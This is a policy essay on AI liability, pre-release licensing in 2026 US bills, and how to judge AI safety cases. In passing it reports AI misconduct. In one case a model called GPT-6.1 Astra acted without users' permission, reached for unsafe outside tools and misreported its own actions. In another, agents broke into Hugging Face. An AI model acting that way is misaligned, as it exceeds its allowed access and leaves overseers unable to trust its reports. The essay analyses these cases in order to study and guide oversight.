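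To test whether the lawsuits caused the decline, the economists used two differences in the law. Between 1999 and 2019, regulators collected accident reports on about 100 kinds of device without publishing them, and patients sued less often over those devices. Suits also fell after 2008, when the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval under the strictest process shielded a device from state claims. Both comparisons supported the main result.

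If AI developers behaved like these firms, suits over agents would slow the release of new agents for some years and make later ones safer. Developers wouldn't move to tools, though, since the firms came back with better products of the same kind. Liability also puts less pressure on developers if, as with the hidden accident reports, nobody outside the company learns what happened, so drafters could strengthen it by requiring developers to report incidents publicly.

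Lawsuits can also delay safety improvements. Lawyers advise device makers to be careful about redesigning a product during a suit, because a new design may look like an admission that the old one was defective. A developer might hold back a safer agent for the same reason. Many American courts restrict the use of later repairs as proof of fault, and a statute could extend that rule to model updates.

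### When liability pays for safer products

Liability can also increase research. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s and found that those with higher expected liability costs generally spent more on research relative to their size. The effect was a 15 percent increase at the average level of liability but became negative at very high levels.

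This pattern fits graded liability quite well. Moderate liability costs would encourage firms to make products safer, while extreme costs would discourage them from making the products at all. But the study compares different firms at one time, so some other difference between them may explain part of the result. It also doesn't show how high an AI developer's costs would have to be to reduce its research, and a developer below that point might respond to higher costs by making its agents safer.

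Users' liability affects what they want to buy. Galasso and Luo summarize an earlier study of theirs, which found that device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, compared with states that did not. Doctors who face less liability have less reason to pay for safer devices. By the same logic, a hospital that could be sued over an AI's mistakes would favor a tool, or an agent with strong limits. A statute that puts all the liability on developers, as the ARCH Act nearly does for catastrophes, reduces this pressure from customers.

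An increase in vaccine trials seems to point the other way, but it is mostly evidence about demand. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein found 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines after three policy changes. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, only one of these concerned liability, a 1986 compensation fund that protected makers of some childhood vaccines from lawsuits. The other two concerned demand. They were a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B and free flu shots for people on Medicare.

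Philipson, Sun and Goldman studied liability alone in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, and found that the large cut in vaccine makers' liability in 1988 lowered prices without affecting safety, because the makers already had to meet the Food and Drug Administration's requirements. No agency plays that role for AI agents today, so removing liability would leave a larger gap than it did for vaccines. If a strong AI regulator existed, strict liability might add little to safety and mainly raise the price of agents. A higher price does harm in the case of vaccines, since more vaccination is the goal, but for Aguirre a higher price for agents would be part of the purpose.

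### What the airplane exemption did to pilots

American sales of small planes fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, while lawsuits against their makers multiplied. Liability may have driven firms out of the market, but the industry had other troubles that could also explain the fall. In 1994 Congress ended makers' liability for planes more than 18 years old.

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that age limit to study the owners and pilots. The makers could not change planes built decades earlier, so any change in accidents had to come from the people using them, as Tabarrok explains in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent, mainly because of a modest change in the amount and type of flying people did, according to the passage quoted in Mother Jones'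 *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013).

This supports Shavell's claim that liability affects the amount of activity, but it was users who did less, because they had lost the right to sue. A shop owner who knows that the developer will pay for every loss has less reason to keep an agent away from the shop's main bank account. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on how careful each side was can give both sides the right incentive to limit their activity, so a drafter has to decide whose activity matters more. For agents, that suggests strict liability toward outsiders, who cannot control the agent, and a reduced award for a customer who ignored the developer's limits.

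### What developers would be giving up

None of these industries offered a potential gain as large as the one Aguirre describes. He thinks AI companies hope to capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion in yearly output by automating work, and he notes that they had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". A passive tool automates less, because a person still has to carry out each step.

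Whether graded liability moves a developer from agents to tools depends on how much more profit it expects from an agent than from a tool built on the same model. No developer is known to have published this figure. If it were $10 billion a year, strict liability would change the decision only if the developer expected to pay more than that in damages each year, which would take something like a 10 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion accident. Few companies would launch a product they believed to be that dangerous. Liability is therefore more likely to lead the largest developers to improve their agents than to replace them with tools. A firm whose agent adds little to its profit is more likely to switch.

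Developers may also discount the payment heavily. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with harm from AI, and that agents working with less human oversight increase the uncertainty. Even under strict liability, victims would have to show which system hurt them.

Agents that companies use only internally weaken the steering effect further. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not on sale. Suppose the firm in the example sells the tool for 90 and also runs an agent internally, which speeds up its research by an amount worth 30. Fewer copies run, so the expected harm is 5. Under a rule that applied only to products on the market, the firm would pay nothing for that harm. Aguirre's rule covers the "creation and operation" of a system, so the firm would owe the 5, but it would still gain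 25. To its customers, the firm would seem to have switched to tools, but it would still have trained the agent.

Aguirre's largest fear also concerns internal use. He thinks AI as good as human researchers could improve itself very quickly. The company would do that work in its own laboratory, for gains that might far exceed ordinary damages. This case supports his call for a regulator of large-scale risks.

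Some firms would prefer to relabel their agents as tools, as carmakers did by staying at level 2 of driving automation. How many succeed depends on how strictly regulators apply the safe harbor's grounds. Honest compliance may also be hard, because the three properties tend to rise together and a firm that wants a strong tool may have to pay for extra work to keep it passive. In the example, spending more than 10 on that work would remove the tool's advantage, even under strict liability.

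### The claim that firms would not stop

Critics writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post, reject the claim that liability would steer firms from agents to tools. They had not heard of any company that stopped doing something because it feared strict civil liability, and they think this is especially unlikely in a business as lucrative as AI. They accept that strict liability can make products safer, but argue that clear duties of care would too, and that courts have handled technical evidence before, for example on chainsaw safety.

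The critics' factual claim is too strong, because liability has led some companies to drop products. According to Econlib, the drugmaker G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four suits over its Copper-7 contraceptive device, then dropped the product because sales were only $11 million a year. Polymer suppliers also left the implant market. These companies faced product liability, and a harsher rule would presumably have pushed them out sooner. But the critics are right about lucrative products, since both markets were small for the companies that left them.

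Their argument about duties of care leaves out Shavell's distinction. High duties can make a developer as careful as strict liability does, but a developer that meets them pays no damages and keeps building agents. The critics would go further and presume fault unless the developer disproves it, as they say the law does for airline accidents. In the example, a careful firm with a 60 percent chance of proving its care would expect to pay 8 and would build the agent. With a 40 percent chance, it would expect to pay 12 and would build the tool. If good practice for agents remains hard to define, reversing the burden of proof could steer firms toward tools nearly as well as strict liability does. It might also be easier to pass into law.

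The critics put the chance of strict liability succeeding below 15 percent, because governments see AI as a race and experts disagree about the danger. No legislature has proved them wrong so far. Firms plan products around the law they expect, so if a rule had a 15 percent chance of passing, they would count only 15 percent of the payment it would require. In the example, that makes the expected payment 3, which is less than the agent's extra profit of 10.

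A reader commented on the post that for small and medium losses, the choice in practice is between strict liability and no liability. Many victims of such losses could not afford to prove fault. That is a good reason to compensate them under strict liability, but liability for losses of that size is the least likely to change what a large developer builds.

Weil replied that his critics were inaccurate in writing that even he thought AI development very unlikely to fit the definition of an abnormally dangerous activity. He thinks courts persuaded of a significant risk of human extinction should extend the doctrine, though he calls this a "substantial doctrinal innovation". His reply does not address whether firms would stop building agents. A developer reading it would learn that courts might impose strict liability but are far from certain to, and would discount that risk much as it would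 discount a pending bill.

### Recent work on AI and liability

Studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on parts of the claim that graded liability steers firms from agents to tools, but none of them models or measures a firm's choice between the two. Trout comes closest, with a model of when insurers would regulate AI developers. He takes the liability rule as given and argues that the scope of liability determines how much insurers can influence a firm. If insurers are good at reducing a kind of harm, he sees that as a reason to make developers more liable for it. An insurer might then charge less to cover a tool than an agent, and the firm would see that difference every year instead of only after a disaster.

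*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that whoever bears the loss decides how much to invest in prevention, and that any party not exposed to the loss will invest too little. Its example is a human supervisor who approves an AI's last step and takes the blame, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error does not. It adds that no jurisdiction has yet allocated this liability deliberately.

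The example shows a drawback of steering firms toward passive products. A tool is safer partly because a person takes the final step, and that person may then be legally blamed. A developer that turned its agent into a tool could escape strict liability and also shift much of the remaining risk to its customers. It would then have less reason to fix errors that a tired employee is likely to approve, and negligence suits against the developer would have to restore that incentive.

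*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts examine how a person and an AI shared the planning of a task. It argues that strict or product liability applies most cleanly when the AI was purely a tool, and that courts need a different analysis when harm results from sustained joint work. It still accepts that strict liability is better for victims when nobody can reconstruct the interaction. For products in the middle, this is close to the reverse of Aguirre's grading. If courts followed it while a legislature enacted his tiers, a developer could face strict liability for an agent under the statute and for a defective tool under case law. That would shrink the difference in liability meant to steer developers toward tools.

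## Licensing autonomous general AI before it is trained or released

Under liability alone, a developer can build an agent without prior approval and pay damages if it causes harm. Licensing requires a public authority to approve the agent first, which matters most where agents earn a company more than it expects to pay in damages. In *How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of his essay, Aguirre proposes separate licenses for development and deployment, which the authority would grant based on safety cases and audits.

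Two of Shavell's four factors, the limits on what firms can pay and the chance that they escape suit, already favor regulation. The cost of running a licensing system also favors it if only a narrow class of AI needs a license. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so an agency might read a few dozen applications a year. If every business that used an agent needed a license, the agency would face hundreds of thousands, most of them for work like the online shop's.

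Developers know more about their systems than regulators do, which still favors liability. Licensing partly reduces this gap by requiring applicants to supply evidence. But the applicant also chooses which tests to run, and a reviewer who does not know what is missing will not ask for it.

Licenses for training and for release guard against different failures. Aguirre warns that once a company has paid for a system, it will feel enormous pressure to use it, and that someone may leak or steal the system. OpenAI had not released the model behind the Hugging Face breach, so a license required only for release would not have covered it. Before training, however, the authority has no model to test and can judge only how the company plans to guard the weights, when it plans to test, and what result would make it stop.

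### From Altman's testimony to the 2026 bills

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke licenses. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts OpenAI's open support for licensing that year with the federal government's later opposition to state rules on frontier AI. In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a short framework under which an independent body would have licensed developers of models like GPT-4, on condition that they tested their models before release and reported incidents.

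The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, turned the idea into a full model bill in 2024. The bill sorted systems into low, medium, high and extremely high concern, at first mainly by training compute. High concern began at 10^26 FLOP. High-concern systems would have needed a permit from a new federal agency, while makers of narrow products such as self-driving cars could have filed a short exemption form. The bill paired a license with an exemption for tools a year before Aguirre did.

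According to the California State Assembly, California's SB 1047, from the same year, would have required safety protocols before training, banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a Board of Frontier Models. Developers would not have needed a license, but would have assessed the risk themselves, subject to outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

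In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal made a new proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar anyone from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in a Department of Energy testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't set a pass mark for the tests.

Under the Trump administration's executive order of June 2, 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

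By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed several mandatory schemes. Some would require developers to get permission before release, and others would let them release without permission but give the government power to stop them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the two newest, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, as the strongest and most comprehensive so far.

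| Text | What the government could do | Who would decide | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Refuse approval before release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Test models before internal or external use, and block release | Commerce, with evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |
| American AI Security Act | Review models before release and after major changes | National Security Agency (NSA) | In House committees |
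| National AI Charter Act | Charter companies, and approve high-risk systems before release | Congress or a new authority | Framework without bill text |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | In House committees, with a revision under way |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Halt a model above stated harm thresholds | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Private draft |
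| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown | Department of Homeland Security | In a House committee |

Which systems a law covers matters as much as the powers it grants. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, but it would not cover that breach because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model.

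None of these texts is close to becoming law. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that might slow the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so supporters of a bill he vetoed would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three newest bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

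### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, requires no license for any model. It would license only private evaluators, which the very largest developers would have to hire. An evaluator would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls the act a "visibility bill" with "a big stick attached".

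The stick is an emergency order, which works in stages:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. It can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. The secretary must warn the developer first unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
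3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings.
4. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs new findings.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it only on limited grounds, such as that it is arbitrary.

Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company could be suspended for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. The order would also cover models that the company later trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, which would block an obvious workaround. Willful violations would carry up to ten years in prison.

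The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so "imminent" applies to the risk and not to the harm. Under a literal reading, a risk that exists today of a disaster in ten years would qualify. A court might read the phrase more narrowly, but the bill should state how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

The evaluators' standard is also weaker than it sounds, because a developer's mitigation counts as "acceptable" when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to produce $50 billion of benefits a year would pass even with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of killing a million people, since the expected harm, at $10 million a life, is $10 billion a year. Aguirre's scheme would instead cap the risk, however useful the model is.

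### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

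The draft would also require developers to test for serious risks, publish safety plans, report major incidents and submit to regular review by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, on which the draft is based, would have limited these duties to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

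Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. A judge protects a company from a mistaken or spiteful order, and can act within a day or two when the case is clear. But the case may not be clear. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused a billion dollars of damage or widespread deaths, so Commerce would be asking a judge to act on tests and forecasts. Anthropic would be subject to the law it drafted and has an interest in a high bar, though that doesn't make its preference for a judge wrong.

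The two approaches could be combined, though neither text does this. The secretary could act at once, and the order would expire after, say, seven days unless a judge extended it.

### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, The Straits Times reports. It did this without a licensing law, using an export-control directive in the same month as the executive order that disclaimed licensing.

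Export-control law governs who may receive a technology abroad and which foreign nationals may receive it in the United States. It works better for chip shipments than for a model that millions of people use online, because a company that cannot reliably identify its foreign users may have to switch the model off for everyone. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rulemaking procedures and court review. A company can still raise constitutional claims, but it has no general right to make the government defend its evidence.

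The episode weakens the common argument that a licensing law would give the government a power it now lacks. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. A statute would add rules about when the government may stop a model, for how long, and who can overrule it. The suspension lasted about half as long as the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit, so under that bill, too, it could have ended before a judge could review the evidence.

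Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would close off other routes to restricting a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. The clause applies only when that risk is the stated reason, so an official who cited foreign espionage instead could still use export controls.

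Anthropic's case also shows why companies might fear an official with discretion. The administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February, four months before the suspension. The Straits Times reports no link between the two, but written reasons and a quick hearing would help show whether one existed.

### A licensing procedure, step by step

None of the American texts sets out a complete procedure for licensing both training and release. Under a full regime, a company planning to train a model for a general-purpose agent would go through the following steps.

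To register, a company tells the authority about its planned training run. Compute is the practical trigger because the company can estimate it in advance, and Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP would catch most large runs. Registration misses companies that train efficiently enough to stay below the threshold or that don't report. Bills from data centers and cloud providers would expose some unreported runs. To cover strong models that need little compute, the statute also needs to require companies to register any agent before selling it.

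A company applies for a license before training by submitting its security and testing plan. The law can license each run or the company as a whole. Laboratories run so many experiments that licensing each one would swamp the authority, so a company license with separate approval for the largest runs makes more sense. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act goes furthest toward licensing whole companies. It would require companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and smaller ones to get a charter from a new authority, with reapproval every 10 years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Ten years is a long time in this field. A charter granted in 2016, two years before the first GPT model, would have lasted until 2026. The framework also doesn't define "AI company".

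A forecast made before training may turn out wrong, so the authority could approve a run in stages and ask for test results before each stage. Aguirre describes chips that would enforce this by computing only a licensed amount and then stopping until they receive new permission. He thinks existing chips can support a first version of his hardware controls, but lawmakers can't assume that such controls will work at scale.

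During review, the authority tests the finished model and reads the safety case. The hardest choice is what happens if it doesn't finish in time. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, gives the NSA 30 days, which can be extended by another 30. After that, the developer may release the model even if the review is unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a similar deadline in a different framework because it makes the review only as strong as the agency's staffing.

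If an agency has three teams and each needs 30 days per model, it can review about 36 models a year. If five developers each submit a new model or major update every month, the agency receives 60 a year, and 24 go out unreviewed if release is the default. Barring release until the agency decides would let officials block a product by doing nothing. For Tier 3 systems this rule is still safer, provided that the developer can ask a court to order a decision after a fixed time. American courts can already compel agencies to take action that they have unreasonably delayed.

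A license can set conditions on what a model may do and for whom. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can already target particular users, purposes, channels of access or missing safeguards, and the same list would work for licenses. An authority could approve a chat version of a model but not a version that runs code, which would move a company from building agents to building tools more directly than liability does. Conditions fail when the company can't enforce them. They have almost no effect once it publishes the weights, so publishing weights should require separate approval.

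The statute has to define what counts as release. The MONITOR Act concerns release, while the SAFE AI Act would also require models to be tested before companies use them internally. That would cover an agent that a company uses only for its own research. If the statute covered only release to outside users, a developer could keep its strongest agent in-house and license a weaker one.

The licensing statute should also specify whether a license affects liability. Aguirre suggests that once regulation exists, complying with it could become the safe harbor from strict liability. That would give developers a strong reason to comply but leave victims uncompensated when the regulator missed a danger. Shavell argues for using both regulation and liability because regulators know too little, so approval is better treated as evidence of care than as a defense. If the statute doesn't address this,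 a developer will cite the 2008 Supreme Court ruling that shields federally approved medical devices from state claims.

**Re-approval after changes.** Under the FRONTIER Act, a "substantial modification" includes publishing the weights, or adding a feature or fine-tuning option that calls for a new risk assessment. A broad definition delays repairs, but developers can get around a narrow one by splitting a large upgrade into small ones. If a 10 percent gain on some test triggered a new review, five updates of 9 percent each would improve the score by 54 percent without one. The authority should compare each version with the last one it approved rather than the last one released. Developers could release urgent safety fixes immediately and notify the authority afterwards.

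A license makes it easier to stop a developer, because the authority can suspend it for a broken condition without proving that a catastrophe is near. California's regulator suspended Cruise's permits in this way. Suspension must also cover copies that customers run, which is possible only if the developer kept control of them. An order under the FRONTIER Act binds anyone who knowingly helps a developer to continue, but in practice it can't stop a copy running on a stranger's laptop.

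An applicant that appeals the refusal of a license should have to show that the refusal was wrong, since it wants to create the risk. When the authority suspends a product it has already approved, the authority should have to show that the suspension is justified. Some of the evidence, such as instructions for making a pathogen, will be too dangerous to publish, so the court needs judges and lawyers with clearance to read it. A new agent should stay off the market while a refusal is appealed, but a court could allow a restricted version of a suspended product to continue.

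### Who should issue the license

| Authority | Proposals that use it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | Center for AI Policy's bill, National AI Charter Act | One mission and its own staff | Takes years to build |
| Existing agency | SAFE AI Act, American AI Security Act | Can start sooner | Has other missions |
| Private evaluators under public license | FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act | Can grow with the industry and pay its salaries | Developers may choose and pay their own examiner |

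Aguirre thinks licensing probably needs a new agency. Jayapal would fund her proposed agency from charter fees, which would free it from yearly budget fights but give it an interest in collecting more fees. A new agency would also start with no experts, and companies can pay them more than the government can.

Among existing bodies, the NSA has staff with security clearances and experience with cyberattacks. Gottheimer says private testers lack both the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews. But an intelligence service discloses little about how it makes decisions, and it may want the hacking abilities it is supposed to contain. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have had the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run a system of private auditors. The FRONTIER Act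 gave that job to a new under secretary.

Commerce's main work is promoting American business, which can conflict with licensing it. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974. More recently, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data center company and major Nvidia customer that they suspected of smuggling chips. According to New York Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarize, the case moved to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. One case does not prove regulatory capture, but a licensing office inside Commerce would need protection from the rest of the department, such as a director whom the secretary can't remove at will.

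Private evaluators would relieve the shortage of staff. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The government would set goals and license private regulators to compete over how to meet them. The foundation argues that evaluators would be careful because they could lose their licenses for biased or shoddy work.

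That discipline is weaker for rare disasters than for ordinary errors. A lenient evaluator could approve dangerous models for years without an accident, and would attract customers in the meantime. Credit rating agencies, whose customers were the banks selling the securities they rated, gave top ratings to many mortgage bonds that failed in 2008. The FRONTIER Act makes the problem worse by protecting licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a careless evaluator would owe victims nothing. The authority could reduce these problems by assigning evaluators itself, setting their fees and retesting a random sample of their work.

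A workable division would have private evaluators do routine testing and a public authority decide on Tier 3 licenses. CAISI could start the work while Congress sets up a more independent body.

### The objections

Altman's support for licensing drew the complaint that large companies like rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The current bills mostly avoid this problem by exempting small firms or, like the FRONTIER Act, reserving the heaviest duties for the largest. But these exemptions can miss a small firm that uses an efficient method to build a strong agent. Basing the license on what a system can do, and charging fees in proportion to revenue, would address both concerns better than exempting firms by size. Companies can also capture the agency later, when its staff hope to work for them. Requiring staff to wait before taking such jobs would partly address this.

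If a model is worth $10 billion a year to its developer and customers, delaying it 30 days for a review costs about $800 million. The review pays for itself if it cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident by more than 0.8 percentage points. It loses money for a product that could never cause such an accident, which is the best argument for keeping the licensed class small. Slow legislation is also a problem. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately.

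American free-speech law is a harder obstacle, because courts are very suspicious of requiring permission before people may speak. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a film censorship board had to act quickly, bear the burden of proof and go promptly to a judge. In 1999 a federal appeals panel struck down export licenses for encryption code as a restraint on speech, but the court withdrew that opinion before the case ended. Courts have not settled whether a trained model is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

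Grading by autonomy helps here because an agent that breaks into a server is acting, whatever its code expresses. A license for autonomous action is therefore easier to defend than one for a passive model that only writes, and a ban on publishing weights would be harder to defend than either. Anthropic's draft fits the 1965 rule better than the FRONTIER Act does, because the draft requires the government to go to a judge before it stops anything.

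Developers could also move abroad. A release license reduces the benefit of moving, because a company that trains its model overseas still needs approval to sell it to Americans. A training license is easier to escape. Aguirre accepts this and wants international agreements for outright prohibitions, backed by control over AI chips, which only a few companies can make. Chip controls have had gaps, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department had to address one that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centers.

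Moving a large laboratory's staff and data centers is expensive, so few American developers would leave to avoid a modest review. A near-ban at Tier 3 would give them much more reason to go. Foreign open-weight models pose a larger problem, because Americans can download them without any company applying for a license. A national authority could still require permission from a firm that builds a commercial agent on one of these models, and that firm is usually within reach of its courts.

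## Judging a safety case

Whoever grants the license or the safe harbor has to decide whether the developer's safety case is credible. Engineers in other fields have long judged safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists cars, health care and high-rise buildings among the things that people now assess with them. For AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to build or release.

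### Claim, argument, evidence and setting

In a safety case, the claim is what the developer wants the assessor to accept, such as a limit on how often something goes wrong. The evidence consists of test results, design documents and records from use. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a bridge between them. The setting is the list of conditions under which the claim holds.

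Suppose the developer of the online shop's agent applies for a license. The agent can read orders, write to customers and buy stock from ten approved suppliers. It can't run code, visit other websites or change its own permissions, and software outside the model blocks payments above $200 a day. A much-shortened case might make two claims:

| Part | Money | Customers' data |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent cannot lose a shop more than $1,400 before the owner notices | The agent reveals one customer's details to another in fewer than 1 task in 10,000 |
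| Argument | The payment software stops the agent at $200 a day, and the owner checks the account every week | The trials resemble a shop's real work, so the failure rate in use will be similar |
| Evidence | The software's code, and a report from hackers paid to get around it | 30,000 trials without a failure |
| Setting | Ten suppliers, no other way to pay, weekly checks | The tested version, messages in English, no new tools |

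An assessor looks for the weakest part of a safety case. In this one it is the weekly check, because an owner who takes three weeks off could lose $4,200. The developer could fix this by making the software stop all payments until the owner confirms the week's purchases.

Safety engineers handle such questions by drawing a boundary around the system. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that the boundary can be too narrow, leaving out risks the designer is responsible for, or too wide, including risks the designer can't control. He adds that engineers usually assess intended use and set aside deliberate attacks. That practice doesn't suit an agent that reads messages from strangers, some of whom will try to trick it. Long also argues that applying these methods to highly capable AI runs into unsolved scientific problems. One is probably that an agent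 able to rent servers or hire people can extend itself past any boundary its developer drew.

Both claims about the shop's agent also assume that it won't look for a way around its permissions. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of this kind of behavior. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model went ahead without asking users for permission and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about what it had done, so an assessor should rely on logs that the agent can't edit, not the agent's own account of its work.

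A long argument can be weak even if every step looks good. In *debate*, a proposed training method, AI systems argue against each other and a human judges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out four claims that a developer using it would have to defend:

1. Training has nearly reached a point where no debater could do better by changing its strategy.
2. At that point the system makes mistakes in at most a small, stated fraction of cases.
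3. Mistakes will not rise above a stated limit as the system goes on learning in use.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that rate of mistakes.

All four claims have to be true for the safety case to hold. An assessor who is 90 percent sure of each one, and whose doubts about them are unrelated, should be only about 66 percent sure of the whole case. The fourth claim is the hardest to support for an agent with wide permissions, because one mistake may be enough to make it false.

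### What an audit can find

The Future of Life Institute asks for stronger assurance at each tier: audits in Tier 1, numerical limits on risk in Tier 2 and mathematical proof in Tier 3. Aguirre wants a guarantee to include the probability of a failure and a reason to believe that figure. An audit doesn't produce such a probability. Auditors try to break the system, either with only a customer's access ("black-box" testing) or with access to its code and weights ("white-box" testing). Finding a failure proves that it can happen, but how much auditors learn from finding none depends on how well they looked.

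A model's safety score also depends on how testers phrase their requests. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) put 160 dangerous requests to 11 language models in 20 versions each, changing details such as capital letters but not the meaning. The safety scores for the best and worst wordings differed by at least 5 percentage points for most models, and by 20 for Mixtral 8x7B. These figures don't show how often a model changed its answer. Levy and Perl quote them for "leading" models, but the models tested were fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

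Car regulators can generalize from a single crash test because engineers understand the physics well enough to know that a car that protects its passengers at 100 kilometers per hour will also do so at 60. Auditors have no comparable theory for predicting whether a model that refused one request will refuse a reworded one, so they should test many wordings and report the worst result along with the average.

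### The rule of three

To put a number on a failure rate, a developer can run many trials and count the failures. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The developer keeps testing until that chance falls to 5 percent:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

This is the rule of three, and the same calculation gave the earlier estimate of the miles a self-driving car would need. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 trials, or about 30,000. "95 percent confidence" means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass such a test no more than 5 percent of the time. With one failure, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in all to support the same claim, and with two failures, about 63,000.

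A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may still be too high. A shop that gives its agent 50 tasks a day would see up to about two failures a year, which is tolerable for misaddressed messages but not for emptied bank accounts. Across 1,000 such shops, the agent would do about 18 million tasks a year. To show that it would empty fewer than one account a year across all of them, the developer would need about 55 million trials without a failure.

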